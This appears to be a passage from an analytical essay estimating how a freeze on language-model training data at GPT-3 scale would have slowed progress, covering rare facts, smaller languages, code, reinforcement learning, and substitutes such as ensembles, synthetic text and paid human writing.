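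Average loss also hides gaps in a model's knowledge of particular subjects. A model won't learn a fact that appears only in documents outside its dataset, however many times it trains on the rest. Missing that fact hardly affects average loss, because few held-out passages depend on it. No experiment here directly measures the effect on rare facts, but results from released models are consistent with it. With more training text, scores on exams and factual questions rose much more than scores on common sense.

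Progress would have slowed more in smaller languages than in English. All other languages together made up about 7% of GPT-3's training text, or 21 billion of the 300 billion tokens. For some languages, developers already face something like a freeze. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that one widely used multilingual collection has only about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian after filtering.

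Code could raise or lower the estimated loss, depending on what the freeze covered. GPT-3's sources were web pages, books and Wikipedia, so a model limited to them would see little code and probably program badly. But if the freeze covered only ordinary prose, code could have replaced part of the missing text. When the 2023 study mixed Python into the training data of a 4.2-billion-parameter model, scores on language tasks held up until code made up more than half of the tokens. Adding even a little code improved scores on two tasks, one that involves turning structured data into sentences and one that involves tracking a changing situation.

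The study suggests that doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes over it would work about as well as training on eight times as much unique text. For 300 billion tokens of prose, that would mean 2.4 trillion useful tokens and a setback of about 7x. This estimate is generous because the experiment used only 84 billion training tokens and a model about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

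Small differences in loss can also come with large differences in test scores, or with almost none. The gap in loss between Llama 3.1-405B and an unlimited model trained for one pass is 0.057 nats, about 3% of the total loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss was lower than Gopher's by less than half that amount, yet Chinchilla scored much higher on MMLU and barely higher on some common-sense tests.

The formula also does not cover reinforcement learning, which became a much larger source of progress after 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues find a similar acceleration a few months earlier, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A loss of 0.53 units equals about nine months of progress at the later rate and a year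 and a half at the earlier one.

A weaker base model might also gain less from reinforcement learning, which can only reward good answers that the model sometimes produces. Nobody has measured how much reinforcement learning could make up for a shortage of pretraining text, so the estimates apply most directly to models from before September 2024.

### Whether developers would have adapted sooner

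The calculation assumes that developers would have worked much as they did, but with less text. A real shortage would have changed their priorities. Villalobos and colleagues note that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and they expect this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. They think the resulting work on synthetic text, other kinds of data and better training methods would probably succeed. One commenter on *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers already ran short some time ago and kept making progress by producing new data.

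Strong weight decay and ensembles did not depend on any discovery made after 2020. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers competing on the small Penn Treebank dataset in the 2010s routinely used ensembles and heavy regularisation. Developers of large models mostly stopped using ensembles and kept regularisation light because fresh text was plentiful. If datasets had stopped growing, they could have returned to both methods within a year or two.

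Developers could also have paid people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that pace, replacing the 15.3 trillion tokens missing from the frozen dataset would take about 1.7 million people one year and cost tens of billions of dollars in wages. Hiring writers would end the freeze rather than compensate for it, but the cost puts a rough upper limit on how much a shortage could have mattered to companies with that much money.

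However, some substitutes that work today would not have been available. The most successful rewriting experiments used models that had learned from trillions of tokens, and a developer limited to 300 billion would have had to build its own, weaker rewriter. The largest data saving that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5x on mathematical text, started from one of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 models, which would not have been available either. Their self-distillation experiment needed no outside model. A 300-million-parameter model trained on its own output plus the original 200 million tokens did about as well as they estimated a single model of any size could.

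Text that a program can check is another substitute, and it does not require a teacher model trained on a large dataset. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned only from synthetic geometry problems. In both areas, a computer can verify the answers. In 2024 they considered it unclear whether synthetic data would work as well for ordinary language, which a computer cannot verify in this way.
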